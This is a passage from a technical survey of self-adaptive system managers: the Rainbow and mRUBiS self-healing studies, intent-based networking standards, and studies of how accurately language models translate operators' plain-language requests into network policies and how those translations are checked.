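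An operator may not be able to predict which strategy will be chosen, but they can read every action either one could take. A mistake in the weights can therefore only lead to a repair that someone has already approved. If the site loses its charts, the operator can look for the strategy, branch and scores that led to the loss, and can correct a bad repair in one place and a bad weight in another.

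A combined manager requires more writing, since somebody has to provide strategies, weights and predicted effects. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* uses the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare qualities two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. This process does not help if the right repair is missing. When the site's peak demand exceeds the data center's capacity, Rainbow can only choose the better of two inadequate strategies.

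Researchers had mostly demonstrated this kind of self-adaptation in small case studies. Cámara, Correia and colleagues applied Rainbow to a large commercial system that monitors and manages networks of devices in renewable-energy plants.

### Linking each rule to its effect on utility

Ghahremani, Giese and Vogel wanted a manager that makes decisions as good as an optimizer's, nearly as fast as a rule-based manager. They worked on self-healing, in which a manager repairs failures in running software. Their test system, mRUBiS, simulates an online marketplace where each shop has 18 software components.

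In *Towards Linking Adaptation Rules to the Utility Function for Dynamic Architectures*, Ghahremani, Giese and Vogel (2016) started from the observation that a repair can raise utility only if something has failed. The manager therefore only has to consider the rules that apply to current failures, instead of searching every possible arrangement of the software.

A working component's utility is the product of its criticality (how much the shop depends on it), its reliability and its number of connections to other components. If the component fails, the shop loses that amount. The manager then plans in three steps:

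1. For each failure, it finds the applicable rules, such as restarting, redeploying or replacing the component.
2. It estimates how much utility each rule would restore and how long it would take. It selects the rule that restores the most, and the faster one if two are equal.
3. It puts the selected repairs in order and carries them out.

Suppose the component that checks customers' identities fails. In this invented example, a restart would restore 24 units of utility per second after five seconds, while replacing the component with a more reliable service would restore 27 after 20 seconds. The manager chooses the replacement because its benefit lasts. The extra three units per second make up for the longer interruption by the 140th second, but if the component fails again before then, the restart would have been better.

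Suppose the component that displays sellers' reputations has also failed, and a two-second restart would restore 3.6 units. The 2018 version of the method repairs the identity check first, because that restores more utility. *Improving Scalability and Reward of Utility-Driven Self-Healing for Large Dynamic Architectures* (Ghahremani, Giese and Vogel, 2020) instead orders repairs by the utility they restore per second. The reputation component then goes first, because its repair restores 1.8 units per second, compared with 1.35 for the identity check. The utility the shop loses, added up over each second of the repairs, is about 601, compared with 619 in the other order. This order delays the identity check by only two seconds, though an operator might well object because customers cannot complete a purchase without it.

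The 2020 study compared this method with two alternatives. One used fixed rules, with the repair for each type of failure and the order of repairs decided in advance. The other gave the same utility function to a commercial optimization program, called a solver. The table gives average planning times in milliseconds for a marketplace of 18,000 components:

| Failures at once | Fixed rules | Rules linked to utility | Solver |
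|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 10.14 | 13.87 | 71.93 |
| 100 | 21.80 | 26.38 | 271.51 |
| 1,000 | 127.80 | 171.31 | 3,611.95 |

Ghahremani and colleagues also compared "reward", the utility that the marketplace accumulated over time. They used failure patterns from three real computer systems and variations on one of them. The linked rules earned the most reward, although the solver matched them when failures arrived one at a time. In a 24-hour run with 1,116 failures, many of them in bursts, the solver did worst because new failures occurred while it was still planning. Over 30 days, fixed rules did much worse than the linked rules or the solver. A poor choice of repair could keep reducing utility long after the failure, whereas slow planning reduced it only until the repair was complete.

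In a further test, repairs failed at random, with success rates as low as 25%. All three methods earned less, but the linked rules still earned the most. The solver's earnings fell the most because it had to keep replanning.

The reward comparison favours the linked rules and the solver in one respect, because it scored all three methods with the same utility function, which the fixed rules did not use. The results therefore show that linking rules to a utility function helps a manager maximize that function, but not that a shop's owner would prefer the outcome. Ghahremani and colleagues stressed that an optimizer maximizes the function someone has written, which may differ from the system's real utility.

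The method is also guaranteed to find the best plan only if repairs do not interfere with one another. Restarting one component usually leaves the others alone, but the trading and batch rules for the three servers would interfere, because each takes a server that the other application needs. Ghahremani and colleagues recommended redesigning rules that overlap. Where that is impractical, the 2018 paper suggested carrying out only the first step or steps of a plan and then planning again. The manager could then account for what the first repair had changed, but it could still move a server back and forth.

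The closed list of repairs protects the operator in the same way as in Rainbow. The manager's choice of repair is harder to predict, because a component's value depends on how many connections it has at the time. Diagnosis is easier, because the manager records each failure, the utility lost, and the selected repair's expected gain and duration. The effort of writing instructions grows slowly with the size of the system, because a few general rules can cover thousands of components, but someone still has to decide how critical each component is.

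### Later combinations

In a later thesis, Ghahremani developed the approach into a system called Venus, which represents rules as patterns in a graph of the software and lets people add patterns while the system is running. A companion system, HypeZon, coordinates several existing policies at runtime, so a manager can use a fast policy when time is short and a more thorough one otherwise. This should reduce the solver's losses during bursts of failures. However, to predict a repair, an operator would also have to predict which policy the manager would use.

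Two combinations from 2026 start with a manager whose decisions are hard to interpret and add rules or limits afterwards. REGUARD adds threshold rules to a learned network controller, and the HAProxy benchmark sets fixed limits on a language model. Unlike Rainbow, neither requires the operator to list every acceptable action in advance. But a limit that only blocks a bad action leaves the system as it was, which may also be harmful. If the language model responds to a failing server by trying to remove three servers at once, blocking the request protects the two healthy ones but leaves the faulty one in service. GPAC's optimizer, by contrast, considers its limits while searching, so it can look for the best permitted action.

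## Instructions in ordinary language translated into policies

Operators who use GPAC or Rainbow have to write their policies in a formal notation. With a language model, they can instead type a request in ordinary language, which software turns into rules, goals or a utility function. Most research on this translation comes from network management, where engineers call such a request an intent.

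*Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), which the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9315, defines intent as a set of goals that a network should meet and outcomes that it should deliver, with no instructions for achieving them. It defines a policy as a set of rules that governs a system's choices. What IBM calls goal policies and utility functions both express intent in this sense, while a "policy" in RFC 9315 is what IBM calls an action policy.

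"When the load on a link exceeds a threshold, send an alert" is a rule, not an intent. One intent listed by Clemm and colleagues is to maximize use of the network even if service worsens somewhat, unless it becomes at least 20% worse than its historical average. A manager could turn this into a utility function with a limit. Another intent calls for extra measurements whenever delays fluctuate significantly, which no system can carry out until someone or something defines "significantly".

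An intent can be vaguer than any of the three kinds of policy, and a system has to translate it into one of them before acting. The result may well be a set of action policies for an older rule-based manager. Clemm and colleagues noted that such rules do not state their purpose, so recording the intent can help settle conflicts between them.

### Goals, limits and utilities in telecom standards

TM Forum, an association of telecom companies, defines an intent as a formal specification. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (2025) explains that a sentence in ordinary language must first be translated into a common format.

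ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026) specifies such a format. Its basic element is a target with a name, a condition and a value, such as "user throughput, greater than, 2 megabits a second", which is a goal policy. A target can also be limited to a certain context, such as a requirement that fewer than 2% of handovers between cells fail when load is above 80%. The format keeps contexts separate from targets because a system that confused them might treat the high load as something to achieve.

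Operators can also rank their targets or attach a utility function. ETSI included utility functions because targets alone give no way to rank solutions that all miss them, as in the earlier example of the three servers in the afternoon. TM Forum's *TR291I Utility* also lets an intent include a utility function, which expresses the business value of possible outcomes.

### From a sentence to a division of servers

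Suppose the operator of the three servers types, "Give trading customers priority, but keep the batch job going."

Li, Vaccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, described a system for similar tasks, including dividing processor cores between two pools of workers. They tested it in simulation. Adapted to the three servers, it would work in these steps:

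1. A language model receives the sentence together with a description of the system, including its capacity, prices and expected demand.
2. The model produces a structured intent, which is a list of clauses of fixed types, such as a deadline, a priority or a minimum amount of completed work. A soft clause states a preference and becomes a weight in an objective function. A hard clause becomes a limit.
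3. The model also chooses settings that the sentence does not mention, such as how long before an expected rise in demand to start extra workers.
4. A program rejects the output if the format is wrong or a setting is outside its permitted values. The operator can read the clauses before they take effect.
5. A conventional controller applies the settings and makes a new decision every second. The language model has no further role until the next request or declared change in conditions.
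6. The system reports back. Under ETSI's specification, it would tell the operator whether the intent is feasible, whether the system has fulfilled it and whether service has since fallen below the target. The operator can also ask what the system changed to fulfil it.

In the third step, a fixed procedure, not the model, sets the deadlines and the weights of the objective function from the clauses, because the model could otherwise choose the objective that Li and colleagues use to score its output. An operator who has checked the clauses therefore knows which objective the controller will optimize.

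The second step is where the operator can lose control, because "keep the batch job going" could be a hard clause or a soft one. As a hard clause, it might guarantee the batch job one server and let the manager make trading as fast as possible with the rest. As a soft clause, it might give batch work the value it had in the earlier dollar function, $100 an hour for each server. The two policies would divide the servers as follows:

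| Demand | Batch job must have a server | Batch job has a value |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 2 trading, 1 batch | 1 trading, 2 batch |
| Late morning | 2 trading, 1 batch | 2 trading, 1 batch |
| Afternoon | 2 trading, 1 batch (2.6 s) | 3 trading, 0 batch (1.5 s) |
| Peak | 2 trading, 1 batch (overloaded) | 3 trading, 0 batch (3.0 s) |

The policies agree only in the late morning. The first overloads the trading site at the peak, and the second stops the batch job from the afternoon onwards. Both are reasonable translations that would pass the format check, so the operator cannot tell from the sentence which one will take effect.

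When a system translates a sentence directly into weights, it may ignore any objective the operator leaves out, as can happen with a utility function written by hand. In *OmniPlan* (2026), a framework for planning networks, a language model picks out the objectives in a request, and the software scores each one. A request to run more tasks in a "green data center" becomes an instruction to reduce hardware and power use. Objectives the request does not mention, such as short delays, count as zero by default.

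### How accurately language models translate

In *Intent Engine*, Islam and Calheiros (2026) collected 716 requests for placing a service on a computer in a small test network. A typical request asks for at least 50 gigabytes of storage on the machine that is using the least memory. Their system extracts the requirements, looks up current values such as memory use, and then checks the result against the list of supported requirements. With GPT-4.1 mini as the language model, it achieved an F1 score of 0.941 out of 1, a measure that falls when a translation leaves out requirements or includes wrong ones. The share of failed placements dropped from 30.8% to 2.1%.

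*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested how well ten models with fewer than ten billion parameters translated the same requests. The best, a version of Gemma 4, scored 0.943 when the prompt included examples and an instruction to reason step by step. A company may therefore be able to get good translations without sending its monitoring data to an outside provider.

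But the same model got every requirement right in only 88% of valid requests, and a single error can put a service on the wrong machine. Many errors came from values the model had to read from the state of the network, such as the lowest memory use. In the two best model families, F1 was at least 0.919 for requirements stated in the request but no more than 0.739 for these values. An ordinary program can look them up reliably, as Islam and Calheiros's system does.

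*Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration* (Martins, Mokrushin and colleagues at Ericsson, 2026) tested a longer process. Given a request such as cloud gaming with a delay of at most 10 milliseconds, the software had to write a formal intent, check its structure and find a suitable service in a catalog. The tests comprised 930 runs with six models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families. The success rate was 90% for requests in ordinary language that the catalog could satisfy. Four of the six models succeeded every time, but the smallest GPT-4.1 model succeeded only 52% of the time. Nearly all the difference between models came from extracting the requirements. The system also rejected every request that no service in the catalog could meet. These models are no longer the newest, so the results are more useful for showing where errors arise than for estimating how often they occur today.

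### Missing details, conflicts and changed meanings

A model may add a detail that the operator did not specify. When a request said only that processor use should stay below 40%, one model that Ahmed and colleagues tested also required the service to run at the edge, meaning close to its users. The best models invented details in only about one response in a hundred.

Models may also drop part of a request. Of the 716 requests, 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or impossible to support, and the models should have rejected them. The best result was 191 rejections, but across all models and prompts, 43% of the responses to these requests contained requirements. Often the model kept the part it could use and silently dropped the rest. In 363 responses to contradictory requests, it kept both halves of the contradiction.

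Martins and colleagues observed a similar problem with GPT-5. When a request combined "ultra-low latency" with a frame rate, which the catalog did not cover, the model sometimes dropped both requirements. A refusal would at least have prompted the operator to reword the request.

Test requests also tend to be tidier than real ones. Ahmed and colleagues rewrote theirs with background information, reordered conditions, and lists full of typing errors. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell by up to 18.8 percentage points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt. The model is therefore more likely to accept a faulty request when an operator is writing in a hurry and is least likely to check the result.

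A request can be clear and still conflict with an existing policy. For example, an operator might give a whole department access to a server when an older policy blocks one team in that department. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) found that language models missed 35–48% of conflicts with existing security policies. The models could usually reason about the rules but failed to find the relevant facts, such as which team belonged to which department, in a long description of the network. Making them look up those facts before deciding reduced the share of missed conflicts by more than 30 percentage points. The study used models as old as GPT-4o, and newer ones may miss fewer conflicts, but any model would need to know which teams are in the department to detect the conflict in the example.

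Network size matters for the same reason. Wessner and Meuser (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, turned help-desk requests into access policies. The best models were up to 96.9% accurate in small networks, but accuracy fell below 20% for some models as networks grew. Wessner and Meuser therefore gave the model only the part of the network that seemed relevant. This makes the task easier, as long as the selection includes the component that causes a conflict.

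Translation errors are hardest to notice when the resulting policy is valid but does not match the request. Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, tested 500 requests to adjust network slices, which are shares of a mobile network reserved for particular uses. A single language model translated 96.8% of them correctly. Some of its 16 incorrect translations were badly formatted, but others were valid policies with the wrong meaning, which a format check would have missed.

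A short instruction can leave details unspecified even when the system carries it out successfully. In one demonstration, an operator asked the system to "decrease downlink throughput by 20% in 5 minutes". The system measured about 22 megabits a second, set a target of 18 and adjusted the slice every second to keep throughput near that target. But "in 5 minutes" could mean "for the next five minutes" or "within five minutes". The operator also did not specify what should happen afterwards. When the policy ended, the controls stayed at their last settings and throughput began to fluctuate sharply.

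In a second demonstration, the operator asked for a ten-minute reduction on one slice and, two minutes later, for a reduction on another. The new policy replaced the first one, although each request was clear about which slice it covered and an operator could have expected both to remain in force.

### Checking a translation before it takes effect

Typing a sentence about the three servers takes a few seconds, far less time than writing a utility function. The operator must then check the translation, so the work saved depends on how easy it is to check. The simplest method is read-back, in which the system presents its interpretation for approval. It works best if the interpretation is short and makes the important choices visible. An operator who had meant only a preference would notice the mistake in "Batch job: at least one server at all times", but probably not in a page of settings.

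A second language model can do some of the checking. Bimo and colleagues had one model fill in a structured contract and another compare it with the conversation, sending any errors back for correction. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 99.8%, leaving one error in 500. The model that filled in the contract was much smaller than the one in the original test, so the improvement did not come from a more capable translator. But a second model cannot determine what an operator meant by an ambiguous sentence, and it may misread the sentence in the same way as the first.

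Reading back every translation takes time, so it helps to know which ones need the most attention. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) generates several translations of each request and uses the model's uncertainty to rank them by risk. It also tries to locate the ambiguous part of a translation. Generating five translations per request worked nearly as well as generating 30. This method could direct an operator to the clause about the batch job, but a model that consistently chose the same wrong reading might not appear uncertain.

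Formal verification can prove that a generated rule matches a specification, but not that the specification matches what the operator wants. In Clarify, a prototype presented in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 writes a new router rule and a short formal specification of what the rule should do. The operator checks the specification, and a verification program checks that the rule matches it exactly.

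The operator must then decide where to put the rule in the existing list. A router follows the first rule that matches, so the same rule can have different effects at the top and at the bottom. Clarify finds a case where the two positions would give different results and asks the operator which result is right. With more possible positions, each answer could rule out half of those remaining.

In a test network with three routers, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly at the first attempt, but the person using Clarify still had to answer 17 questions about where the rules should go. More accurate models would not remove those questions, because the answers were not in the requests. The problem is common in practice. Mondal and colleagues found conflicting overlaps in 38% of the 11,088 access lists they examined on a university network, or about 19% after leaving out pairs in which one rule was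 a special case of the other. They described Clarify as a toy demonstration and said it needed much more testing with real operators.

The operator of the three servers could answer a similar question: "At the peak, should the batch job keep a server if the trading site becomes overloaded?" Answering it is easier than choosing between a hard clause and a soft one, and resolves the same ambiguity. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends asking a few such questions before generating any changes, and recording the answers with the intent.

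Trial runs can reveal consequences that the operator would not think to ask about. ETSI's specification lets an operator request a feasibility check or a simulation before the network changes. If the operator asks for 20% lower energy use, one solution might reduce coverage and another might reduce the number of users, and the system can present both. TM Forum's *TR291G Preference of Intent Handling Outcomes* has the system report the predicted effects of each solution instead of its technical details. A suitable preview for the three servers would be the table of divisions at each level of demand. It would be only as accurate as the performance model and would cover only the levels of demand that someone included.

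An approved translation can also change later if the system translates the same sentence again. When Li and colleagues trained their model on new kinds of request, it lost about a quarter of its improvement over the default settings on earlier kinds. When the network's conditions changed between rounds of training, it lost about two-thirds. Including stored examples from earlier rounds in the training kept the loss to 7% or less. An operator can also store the approved clauses and use them instead of the original sentence as the record of what the system should do. A software update would then not turn the batch job's guaranteed server into a preference, though the controller's settings may still need to change with conditions.
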